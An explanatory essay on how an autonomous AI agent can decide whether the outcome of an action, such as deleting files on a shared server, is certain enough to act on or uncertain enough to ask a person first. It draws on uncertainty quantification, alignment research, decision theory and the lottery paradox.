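# How an agent can classify the outcomes of its actions as certain or uncertain, and what follows when the classification is unreliable

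## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts as well as predicts, for example by moving files, sending messages, placing orders or steering a machine. Outcome classification is the rule an agent uses to label the outcome of a proposed action certain or uncertain. When the agent labels an outcome certain, it acts on its prediction; otherwise it asks a person, waits for more information or leaves the action alone. Any agent that works without somebody checking each step needs a rule of this kind. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend, have treated a version of it as an open problem since 2014.

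The problem is hard because the agent uses its own model of the world to label outcomes as certain or uncertain. If the model is wrong about a situation, the label can be wrong too, and the agent may have no way to tell.

An agent might have the job of clearing files from a server that several departments of a company share. Its log holds 200 past deletions, none of which destroyed a file that anybody needed. It proposes to delete a folder of old spreadsheets in a directory where it has not worked before. All 200 deletions took place elsewhere on the server, and the log contains no evidence about whether the new directory resembles the old ones. Much longer records have had the same gap. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) mentions a self-driving car accident that killed the driver, the first such death in 130 million miles of testing.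 It cites Varshney and Alemzadeh, who attributed the failure to extremely rare circumstances.

### Outcomes, chance and ignorance

Deleting files has many consequences. It frees disk space, for example, and months later a colleague may open a folder and find it empty. No agent predicts every consequence, so "outcome" here means only the part of what follows an action that the designers ask the agent to predict, at a chosen level of detail and up to a chosen time. For the server agent, the outcome is whether, within a year of the deletion, anyone needs a deleted file that has no surviving copy. The deletion is destructive if someone does and harmless otherwise. The outcome depends on both the agent's choice and facts outside its control, such as whether a backup exists.

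Uncertainty about an outcome comes in two kinds. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates them with a coin that somebody has just handed you. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you could not predict the next flip. This is chance (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains when you know the odds. If you have flipped the coin only a few times, you are also unsure whether it is fair. This is ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which is uncertainty about what the odds are. More flips reduce ignorance but not chance, and they reduce it slowly. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error in the estimated odds shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. For a roughly fair coin, the typical error is about 16 percentage points after ten flips and 1.6 points after a thousand.

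The two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as a person calling a coin flip, but only the doubt about the word can be removed, by checking a dictionary. They also borrow an example from Kull and Flach in which one weather forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another puts it at 20% but has little data and would not be surprised to be far off. A single probability does not show how confident the forecaster is in it.

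Suppose a nightly backup job on the server fails at random one night in fifty, and the agent knows this rate. If the agent deletes a file, relying on last night's backup, there is a 2% chance that no copy exists. In the new directory, the agent does not know whether the backup job runs at all. That is ignorance, which the agent could remove by asking the administrator. But what counts as chance depends on what the agent can observe. If it gains access to the backup log, it can look up whether last night's job failed, and the 2% uncertainty disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point with two classes of objects that overlap on one measurement but can be separated when the learner adds a second.

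Economists and decision theorists made a related distinction long before machine learning. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, as an insurer may know the yearly rate of house fires, and "uncertainty" where the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to form such a group. Luce and Raiffa's *Individual decision making under uncertainty* (2012), a reissued chapter from their 1957 textbook, distinguishes three classes: under certainty, each action leads to one specific outcome; under risk, the decision-maker knows the probability of each possible outcome; under uncertainty, those probabilities are unknown or have no clear meaning. Most real decisions fall somewhere between the last two, including the one about the spreadsheets, where the agent has some idea of how likely they are to matter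 but cannot defend a specific figure. Outcome classification has only two labels, so its "uncertain" covers both risk and uncertainty in the older sense. By Knight's test, the 200 deletions support a probability only if the new directory belongs to the same group.

The kind of uncertainty an agent faces matters when the agent can wait or learn more before deciding. Knight conceded that in a single isolated case the difference doesn't affect conduct, because the person acts on a best guess either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians, who express all uncertainty as probability, often argue similarly about an agent that has to decide at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman respond that many decisions can wait and that some actions are taken only to reduce uncertainty. The server agent, for example, can leave the folder alone until Monday and ask, which is worth doing if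 its doubt comes from ignorance but often pointless if it comes from chance.

### The two errors and where they come from

A classification with two labels can be wrong in two ways. The dangerous one is false certainty, which means labelling an outcome certain when it is not. For example, an agent might label deleting the spreadsheets as certain to be harmless and delete them, and in January the finance staff come looking for last year's figures. Image classifiers make milder errors of this kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that the network EfficientNet misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

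Needless uncertainty is the reverse error, in which the agent labels an outcome uncertain when it could have predicted it. Each case does less harm, but still does some. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that is learning what people value and spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, the programmers have long since lost interest. Similarly, an agent that asks about every temporary file uses up the attention people would have given to the one important question.

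False certainty has a particular source that will matter a good deal. An agent can only consider the descriptions of the world that its design lets it represent, and that set is its hypothesis class. Give the server agent a class of two hypotheses:

- files that nobody has opened for 90 days are unneeded;
- files in temporary folders are unneeded.

Suppose all 200 files in the log were old and sat in temporary folders. Both hypotheses then fit the log perfectly, but they make different predictions about an old spreadsheet in an ordinary folder. The agent can treat that difference as a reason to ask.

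Suppose the finance department opens its year-end files once a year, and a clerk has left some of them in a temporary folder, where nobody has touched them for 200 days. Both hypotheses wrongly imply that the files are unneeded, and because they agree, the agent labels the outcome certain. The true description ("finance needs these every January") was never in the class of hypotheses. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true description, and most guarantees about agents of this kind depend on it.

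Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two gaps and count both as ignorance. The first is between the hypothesis the learner has picked and the best hypothesis in its class, and more data tends to close it. The second is between the best hypothesis in the class and the best possible predictor, and more data of the same sort doesn't shrink it unless someone enlarges the class. Only the first looks like ignorance to the agent, because the second leaves no rival hypothesis that makes different predictions.

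Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is calibrated, 95 in 100 of the deletions to which it gives a 95% probability of being harmless turn out harmless. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate for each kind of deletion. For example, if 950 of 1,000 deletions are in temporary folders and harmless, and the other 50 are in the finance directory and destructive, an agent that gives every deletion a 95% probability of being harmless is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every deletion in the finance directory. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same criticism using the example of a medical patient, who wants to know how reliable a test is in her case and learns little from its average reliability.

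### How the question entered AI alignment

The alignment version of the problem began with a different worry, about how to teach machines what people want. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a system that learns from examples labelled good and bad. If the good examples are happy people and the bad ones are people suffering needlessly, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are valuable. A system following this rule might build cheap animatronic figures. The agenda proposes that the system find the dimensions along which its training examples give no information (here, whether the smiling thing is a person) and ask its operators about them.

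*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists this problem as the first of eight research topics and calls it inductive ambiguity identification. Induction means inferring a general rule from examples, and it is ambiguous when the examples fit more than one rule. The early papers were mostly about which outcomes people want, whereas outcome classification is about what an action will do. The server example involves both questions, because the agent can predict with near-perfect accuracy that the spreadsheets will be gone and still not know whether anybody will miss them.

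Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious. They discover that the Soviet tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, and that the network has learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its training data contain no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and query a human.

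The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects several decades of retellings, finds no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree about nearly everything, including the decade, the kind of tank, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. Even Dreyfus and Dreyfus, whom Taylor and colleagues cite, called it a legend in 1992, and in their version the network was looking for tanks hidden in a wood. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network might be responding to brightness, though nobody seems to have confirmed that it was. The underlying fault is real but usually less severe than in the story. The essay cites an experiment by Torralba and Efros (2011) in which a classifier trained to find cars in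 one image collection fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on another, a mild case of the failure in novel situations that makes the classification hard to trust.

The parable is still a useful illustration, partly because it shows that asking questions is not enough. A useful question has to separate two rules that both fit the evidence. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a tank classifier that has already settled on brightness before it consults its user. It generates fields of random pixels at medium brightness and asks whether they are tanks. The user says no each time, and the classifier concludes that tanks require quite strong sunlight, which only refines the wrong rule. The server agent would make the same mistake if it asked whether it may delete a file 85 days old, then one 88 days old, and so refined its age limit without ever asking whether age was relevant.

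One commenter on the Arbital page doubted that this is a problem of inference. The commenter argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what a person would say about an unfamiliar picture, so the difficulty must be getting the system to care about the answer. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot yet rely on that understanding. The objection is somewhat persuasive for an agent with broad knowledge of offices, which could guess that finance departments keep spreadsheets for a reason, but it is less persuasive for the particular folder, because general knowledge cannot reveal whether these files are the only copies.

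Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that, after a certain period, "the system makes zero significant mistakes". They accept that this may seem extreme by the ordinary standards of machine learning, but in some systems one small mistake can be catastrophic. Even if the server agent were perfectly calibrated and right 95% of the time, it could still make ten destructive deletions in its next 200. They point to a precedent in "knows what it knows" learning, whose guarantees depend on realizability. The standard also needs a limit on questions, because an agent could avoid mistakes by asking about every deletion, but it would then save no work. Before anyone can count significant mistakes, they also have to say which differences between outcomes matter. For example, losing a duplicate of a holiday photograph matters less than losing the only copy of the accounts.

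## Choosing what counts as a certain outcome

Designers can define "certain" in at least five ways, and an outcome such as a deletion can be certain under one definition and uncertain under another. All five use p(z), the probability that the agent's model assigns to each outcome z of an action the agent is considering.

- *Single outcome*: the model allows only one outcome, so p(z) = 1 for some z. This is close to what Luce and Raiffa meant by certainty.
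- *High probability*: some outcome has p(z) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose.
- *Low spread*: a measure of how widely the probabilities spread stays below a bound. One such measure is entropy, H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), in bits. Another, for outcomes that are numbers, is variance, the average squared distance from the mean.
- *Known odds*: the agent can guarantee that ½ Σ |p(z) − P(z)| ≤ α, where P(z) is the true probability. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and P give to any event.
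- *Equal value*: max L(z) − min L(z) ≤ δ over all outcomes that are still plausible, where L(z) is the loss (the harm or cost) if z happens.

The known-odds definition comes from *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), a method for planning from recorded data. Under this definition, a situation counts as unknown if the agent cannot show that its model is accurate there, even if it is.

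Four example deletions show how the definitions differ. In the table, ε is 5%, the entropy bound is half a bit, α is 1%, and δ is well below the harm of losing a needed file. An outcome counts as plausible if its probability is above one in a thousand.

| Deletion | Single outcome | High probability | Low entropy | Known odds | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a file that finance will need again, relying on a backup job that fails one night in fifty | uncertain | certain | certain | certain | uncertain |
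| Runs a faulty script that removes either the right folder or the only copy of the accounts, with even odds | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | certain | uncertain |
| Leaves the server in one of 50 harmless states, which the agent knows to be equally likely | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | certain | certain |
| Leaves the server in one of 50 harmless states, with odds that the agent has never measured and assumes to be equal | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | certain |

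In the backup case, the file survives with 98% probability and the entropy is only 0.14 bits, so a definition based only on probabilities classifies the outcome as certain. The equal-value definition doesn't, because a 2% chance of losing the file is plausible and losing it is much worse than keeping it. Running the faulty script is like tossing a fair coin, in that the agent knows the odds but not the outcome. Knowing the odds lets the agent calculate the average harm from running the script, but isn't a reason to run it.

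Entropy and variance can also give opposite classifications. Suppose one deletion has a 1% chance of destroying 1,000 needed files and otherwise destroys none, while a second has a 50% chance of destroying one needed file and otherwise destroys none. The first has an entropy of 0.08 bits and a variance of 9,900, and the second has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 0.25. If the agent counts an outcome as certain when its entropy is below half a bit, it labels the first deletion certain and the second uncertain. If it instead requires a variance below 1, it labels the first uncertain and the second certain.

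*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) derives both measures, variance and entropy, from a decision and a loss for each combination of action and outcome. The agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss under its own beliefs, and its uncertainty is the expected loss of that action. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for every outcome and the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best choice is to state one's actual beliefs, and the expected loss is the entropy. Entropy is therefore the right measure for an agent that publishes forecasts, but an agent that deletes files has a different loss and so needs a different measure.

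### How the description changes the label

The 50 harmless states might differ only in where the file system has put the remaining data on the disk. Their entropy is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, which is more than eleven times the bound in the table, even though nobody cares about the differences between them. If the designers group the 50 states into a single outcome, "harmless", its probability is 1 and the entropy is 0, although nothing about the server has changed.

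Splitting outcomes into finer categories never lowers entropy, because the entropy of the fine description equals that of the coarse one plus the average entropy within each coarse category. Splitting also never raises the probability of the most likely outcome. The known-odds definition has the same weakness, because finer categories leave less evidence for each. If the agent had recorded which of the 50 states followed each of its 200 past deletions, the total variation distance between the recorded frequencies and the true odds would typically be about 0.2, twenty times the limit in the table.

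This problem arises with language models whenever several sentences express the same fact. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) mentions semantic entropy, which groups sentences with the same meaning and takes the entropy over the groups, so differences in wording alone add nothing. If a model splits its probability between "nobody needs this folder" and "this folder is not needed", its uncertainty is only about phrasing, since both sentences say the same thing about the folder.

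Describing an outcome too coarsely is more dangerous than describing it too finely, because it makes the agent falsely certain rather than needlessly uncertain. If the outcome is "the delete command finishes without an error", the agent can predict it almost perfectly and label every deletion certain, including the ones that destroy the accounts.

The equal-value definition removes most of this dependence. All 50 states have the same loss, so the difference between the best and the worst is zero regardless of how many states there are or how likely each one is. The description only has to be fine enough to separate outcomes whose losses differ.

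The definition of "plausible" still has a weakness, because the cut-off applies to each outcome separately. Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of disaster, and a detailed model splits the disaster into 50 variants with a probability of 0.04% each. Every variant falls below the 0.1% cut-off, so the agent labels the outcome certain. The designers can prevent this by letting the agent ignore unlikely outcomes only if their combined probability is below 0.1%.

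### What the agent has to know about values

The equal-value definition requires a loss function, and the agent's may be wrong. Suppose the 50 states also differ in the "last modified" dates on the surviving files. The agent's loss function ignores dates, so the agent labels the outcome certain, but the company's auditors use those dates to establish when somebody changed an invoice. The agent predicted the state of the server well enough but was wrong about what people need, which is the kind of uncertainty that Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with.

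An agent that is unsure what people need can use several loss functions and call an outcome certain only if the plausible outcomes are about equally good under each of them. This protects the auditors if one of the loss functions gives weight to dates. If none of them does, the agent is no safer than before. But if the agent considers enough loss functions, some difference will matter under at least one of them, and the agent will ask about every deletion. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that the right loss can be hard to know in practice, and mention treating the loss itself as random as one way to cope. The difficulty is then in choosing probabilities for the candidate losses.

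An outcome also counts as certain when all the plausible results are about equally bad. If deleting the folder would destroy the accounts in every plausible case, the outcome is certain, and the agent should leave the folder alone. "Certain" means only that the agent can rely on its prediction of how good or bad the result will be.

The equal-value definition looks at the gap between the best and worst plausible outcomes and ignores how likely they are. A less strict version weights each outcome by its probability. Suppose leaving a folder in place means a loss of 1 unit in wasted space, a harmless deletion loses nothing and a destructive one loses 100. With a 2% chance of destruction, deleting has an expected loss of 2, so the agent leaves the folder. If it could find out in advance which case it was in, it would delete in 98% of cases and leave the folder in the rest, for an expected loss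 of 0.02. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.98 units. Decision theorists call this figure the expected value of perfect information, and it is zero when no answer would lead to a better choice than the one the agent would have made anyway. It suits an agent deciding whether a question is worth somebody's time. However, it requires reliable probabilities as well as a loss function, whereas the version based on the gap requires only a list of plausible outcomes.

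### Time horizon and baseline

Whether a deletion's outcome counts as certain can depend on the period considered. Right after the command runs, the agent can be nearly sure that the files are gone and that nobody has complained. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that somebody will need a deleted file for the first time. The chance that the deletion has proved destructive is then 4.9% after five months, 5.9% after six and 11.4% after a year. With ε = 5%, the label changes from certain to uncertain when the period is extended from five months to six.

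The state at a later time may be easier to predict than the state at an earlier one, because things settle down. If the company mirrors the server on several machines, nobody can say which mirror will drop the file first, but all of them will have dropped it by the next morning. However, the chance that something has gone wrong at some point cannot fall as the horizon gets longer.

If the horizon is too short, the agent can miss the harm entirely. Suppose the server keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days. Every deletion then looks harmless over 30 days, because anybody who misses a file can restore it. The horizon has to extend well past the point when people can no longer undo the action, which for finance files means at least until the next year-end. But prediction errors build up over a long series of actions. In the guarantee that Kidambi and colleagues prove, the allowance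 for an error of α at each step grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon.

Designers also have to decide whether the label applies to the outcome itself or to the difference that the action makes. Suppose the server has a failing disk and a 10% chance of crashing tonight whatever the agent does. Tomorrow's state is uncertain, so an agent that looks only at the outcome will hesitate to delete even an empty folder. If it compares deleting the folder with doing nothing, it finds that the deletion doesn't change the chance of a crash.

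Deleting the folder and leaving it alone can each carry a 10% risk of a crash even if deletion prevents a crash in some circumstances and causes one in others. To rule this out, the agent has to predict the outcomes of both options under the same circumstances, by computing L(delete, s) − L(leave, s) for each plausible state s of the facts outside its control. The log cannot confirm these predictions directly, because it records what followed each deletion but not what would have happened if the agent had left the same folder alone.

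Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either. If the disk is 98% full, leaving the folder in place may stop tonight's database job. An agent that treats the outcome of inaction as certain by definition will overlook this risk.

### The dispute over chance and ignorance

The known-odds definition counts an outcome as known only when almost all the remaining doubt is chance, so it needs a line between chance and ignorance. Where this line falls depends on what the agent can observe, as in the backup log example. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss for somebody who knows the coin's full physical state. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention that varies with the model class and the features available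 to the model.

The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the labels "ignorance" and "chance" only communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this argument to chatbots, whose doubt counts as ignorance while they may still ask another question and as chance once they stop asking. This is awkward for classifying outcomes, because an agent that never asked questions would have no ignorance by this standard.

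Another criticism is that chance doesn't need a separate kind of probability. *It's all in your head* (2026) follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that every probability, even that of a coin landing heads, is a person's degree of belief. You can still draw a similar distinction between ignorance and chance on this view. De Finetti proved that if you think the order of the flips carries no information, your beliefs are mathematically equivalent to beliefs about a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Your doubt about the bias then corresponds to ignorance, and the doubt that would remain if you knew the bias corresponds to chance.

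The more practical complaint is that researchers measure different things under the same two names. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner with only two hypotheses left, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. The learner's ignorance is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. For an agent about to delete a folder that is either entirely needed or entirely useless, only the disagreement measure gives a sensible warning. Estimates used in practice may not separate chance from ignorance well either. Kirchhof and colleagues report a study by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve estimation methods, in which the scores for chance and for ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

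Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities that interest researchers. They instead define the reducible part of an agent's uncertainty as its present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it would expect to have left after unlimited new data. This difference depends on the loss function, how the agent learns and how it gathers the data.

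Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on how the data is gathered. In a version of Young's example adapted to the server, all of an agent's records come from temporary folders, where whether a file is needed is as random as a fair coin flip. In the finance directory, every outcome depends on whether the department still uses its files, which the agent initially considers equally likely to be true or false. Records from temporary folders contain no information about that fact. The standard measure of ignorance is how much learning the fact would reveal about the outcome, and it stays at one bit whether the agent has 200 records or 200 million. A common definition counts uncertainty as ignorance only if more data removes it, so it would not count this uncertainty as ignorance, even though a single case from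 the finance directory would settle the question and so rule out chance as the explanation.

Young replaces the two categories with three: chance, ignorance that more data of the same kind would reduce, and ignorance that only data from a different source would reduce. Data that rarely includes a relevant record is not much better than data that never does. In a noisier version of the example, at least a quarter of the original ignorance remains while the expected number of records from the new directory is below one half. Someone could object that "reducible" always meant reducible by data of some kind. Young answers that this gives up the usual definition, and that in practice people nearly always mean more data of the same kind.

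The split also has defenders. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, cite Sale and colleagues, who blame the trouble on the current mathematics rather than the distinction. Alamri and colleagues argue that the choice of a loss determines the terms for both kinds of uncertainty. They score a model by how implausible its predicted outcomes are under the true probabilities, then divide the average score into three parts. The first is the average spread within each hypothesis, which corresponds to chance. The second is the disagreement among hypotheses, which corresponds to ignorance. The third, which they call bias, is the gap between the model's combined prediction and the truth.

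The year-end file that a clerk left in a temporary folder shows why the bias matters. Both of the agent's hypotheses implied that the file was unneeded. If they imply this with full confidence, the terms for chance and ignorance are both zero, but the bias under logarithmic loss is infinite because the model gives probability 1 to something that will not happen. The agent can compute the terms for chance and ignorance from its own model, but computing the bias requires knowing the truth. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether a model has the right categories as a separate kind, called ontological uncertainty. In this case, the agent sorted files by age and folder, but the time of year determined whether the file was needed.

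The critics are right that any line between chance and ignorance depends on a model and a source of data. This matters less for outcome classification, because the agent only needs to know whether a particular source, such as the backup log or an email to the finance department, could change its decision. Designers can list the sources it has. The bias is a more serious problem, since none of the five definitions lets the agent detect it from inside the model.

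The equal-value definition suits the server agent's decision about whether to delete the folder, though the other definitions suit other tasks. The agent should use a time horizon that extends past the next year-end and compare deleting the folder with leaving it alone.

| Use | Definition | What the designers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a simple system whose rules they know completely | Single outcome | A complete and correct model |
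| Predicting one specific event, such as whether a backup will succeed | High probability | ε and a fixed description of the event |
| Forecasting a quantity, or publishing probabilities | Low spread (variance for a quantity, entropy for probabilities) | A bound, and a description no finer than the forecast needs |
| Planning many similar actions, where average results matter | Known odds | α and enough relevant records to support a guarantee |
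| Deciding whether to take an action that could do harm | Equal value | A loss function, δ, a rule for what is plausible, a horizon and a baseline |

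## Setting the threshold for one action and for a sequence

Every definition of certainty requires designers to choose a number, such as ε or the probability below which an outcome no longer counts as plausible. They can derive that number from how much harm each of the two classification errors would do.

### The cost rule

Suppose asking the finance department a question takes 1 unit of staff time, losing a needed file wastes 250 units, and the staff always answer correctly. If p is the probability that a deletion is destructive, deleting without asking loses an expected 250p units, while asking takes 1. The agent should therefore delete without asking if p is below 1/250, or 0.4%. In general, the threshold is the loss from asking divided by the loss from the harm. When there are only two outcomes, this threshold also provides the cut-off that the equal-value definition needs, because the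 agent can ignore the destructive outcome if its probability is below 0.4%.

Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for programs that sort inputs into classes and may decline to answer. An error carries a penalty of 1, declining carries a penalty of c, and the program should answer only if its most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. With the server's figures, c is 1/250, so the agent needs to be more than 99.6% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c varies from case to case, which the server agent needs because files differ in value. If losing a holiday photograph carries a penalty of 10 units, the threshold for the chance of error is 10%, and if losing the accounts carries a penalty of 100,000, it is 0.001%.

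The agent doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer because both are above 0.8. The server agent only has to know whether p is below 0.4%, not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. Errors matter more near the threshold. If p is really 0.6% and the agent estimates 0.2%, it will delete at an expected loss of 1.5 units, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. Chow assumed that the program knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which his rule performed badly when the estimates were significantly wrong.

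A lower threshold means fewer losses but more questions. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's finding that if you plot errors against refusals, the slope of the curve equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4%, the agent would have to ask about roughly 250 more deletions to prevent one more loss, which is the break-even point. At 0.04%, it would have to ask about roughly 2,500 more.

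The threshold changes if asking is less reliable or if another option does less harm. If the staff would wrongly approve one in five of the destructive deletions, asking prevents only four-fifths of the harm, and the threshold rises to 0.5%. If leaving the folder alone wastes disk space worth only half a unit, leaving it is better than asking, and the agent should delete only when p is below 0.2%.

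### The same threshold over 250 deletions

Suppose the agent makes 250 deletions, each with a risk of exactly 0.4%. The chance of losing at least one file depends on how the failures are related.

| How the failures are related | Example | Chance of at least one loss | Average number of files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all coincide | Each deletion removes a needed file and relies on the same backup, which has a 0.4% chance of being corrupt | 0.4% | 1 |
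| They are independent | The folders belong to unrelated projects | 63% | 1 |
| No two coincide | Exactly one of the 250 folders holds the only copy of a needed file, and the agent does not know which | 100% | 1 |

The 63% comes from multiplying: the chance that all 250 deletions are harmless is 0.996²⁵⁰, or about 37%.

The average loss is one file in every row, because averages add up regardless of how the failures are related. One lost file counts for 250 units, as do 250 questions. If the harm from each loss adds to the harm from the others, the cost rule works as well for the sequence as for a single deletion. A 63% chance of losing at least one file then does not justify lowering the threshold, because the extra questions would outweigh the files they saved.

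The rule goes wrong if the first destructive deletion would bankrupt the company, because the company would also lose all its later earnings, which the figure of 250 units leaves out. The rule can also go wrong when many losses come at once, since a company that could survive losing one file a year for 250 years might not survive losing 250 files in a night.

In these cases, designers can set a limit for the whole run, such as at least a 99% chance of no loss in 250 deletions. Dividing the permitted 1% risk equally allows each deletion a 0.004% chance of loss, a hundredth of the earlier threshold. This keeps the total risk within 1% however the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Designers could raise the per-deletion limit only to 0.00402% if they knew the failures were independent,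 but to 1% if they knew the failures all coincided.

If asking still counts as 1 unit of harm, a limit of 0.004% treats a lost file as 25,000 units. The limit also depends on the length of the run. After 25,000 independent deletions at 0.004% each, the chance of at least one loss is back to 63%, so designers have to decide what period the 1% covers. They can divide the 1% unequally, so that the agent uses almost none of it on temporary files and keeps the rest for folders that are harder to judge.

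### The lottery paradox

The case where exactly one of the 250 folders matters has the same structure as a logic puzzle that the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to accept anything with a probability above 99%. You should then accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000. Together, these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, but you also accept that one will. Similarly, the server agent could label each of its 250 deletions certain to be harmless while knowing that one of them is destructive.

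Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes the paradox as a conflict among three principles:

- it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to give it a probability above some threshold short of 1 (the Lockean thesis);
- if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together;
- it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

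*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) weakens the second principle by treating the combination of beliefs as a "lossy" rule, and accepts that inconsistent beliefs can sometimes be rational. When the server agent combines two labels that each have a 0.4% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are right can be as low as 99.2%, and that minimum falls with every label the agent adds.

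*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) changes the first principle instead. It holds that a high probability is not enough for belief. The probability has to be "stably high" (Leitgeb, *Lecture 3*, 2014), which means roughly that it stays high if you learn something else that your beliefs don't rule out. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9%, but it falls to 50% if you learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. You therefore shouldn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, which removes the contradiction.

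Stability is a demanding standard for an agent. Suppose the 250 folders belong to unrelated projects, with an independent 0.4% risk for each. If the agent learned that at least one of the first two folders was needed, the probability that deleting the first is harmless would drop from 99.6% to about 50%. By this standard, the agent couldn't label any of the deletions certain. But if it considered only whether the first folder is needed, the 99.6% would be stable. The label would therefore depend on how finely the agent describes the possibilities, as it does with entropy. It would be simpler for the agent to treat "certain" as permission for one deletion and calculate the risk of the whole run separately.

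### Prohibitions with a risk threshold

An operator may want an absolute rule, such as never destroying the only copy of the accounts, whatever the benefit. If the harm has infinite cost, the cost rule gives a threshold of zero, and the agent has to ask before any deletion that carries any risk of that harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes the same difficulty for moral theories with absolute prohibitions. Such a theory forbids almost every act if any risk of a violation is enough, and almost none if the violation must be certain. A threshold between the two avoids both results but brings back the problem with sequences, because actions that each fall below the threshold can together exceed it.

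Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) makes this objection with an example that Tarsney restates in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. Your moral theory requires you to kill a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person. For each skier, the probability of innocence is just below the theory's threshold, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both. The result looks stranger still if one bullet could hit both skiers, because the theory would then seem to allow two shots but forbid a single shot with the same effect.

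The server agent could face the same problem if its threshold were 1% and deleting each of two folders carried an independent risk of 0.6%. It could delete the folders with two separate commands but not with a single command, because the combined risk is about 1.2%.

Tarsney replies that shooting both skiers involves two choices, even with one bullet, and that a theory of this kind should judge each choice separately. He admits this has an odd consequence. If you can only shoot both or neither, you have just one choice, so the theory forbids shooting both merely because you cannot shoot them separately. His reply might be acceptable as a theory of which acts are wrong, but it is little use to an operator who wants the accounts to survive. An agent that judged each deletion separately could make 250 deletions, each with a 0.6% risk of disaster, and have a 78% chance of causing at least one.

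Tarsney also responds to the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose that keeping an obligation is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking it is worse than any ordinary harm. Once the risky option has at least a 50% chance of breaking the obligation, the safe option is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney presents the 50% threshold as a minimum standard of caution that other arguments could make stricter. An operator protecting the accounts would want a stricter one.

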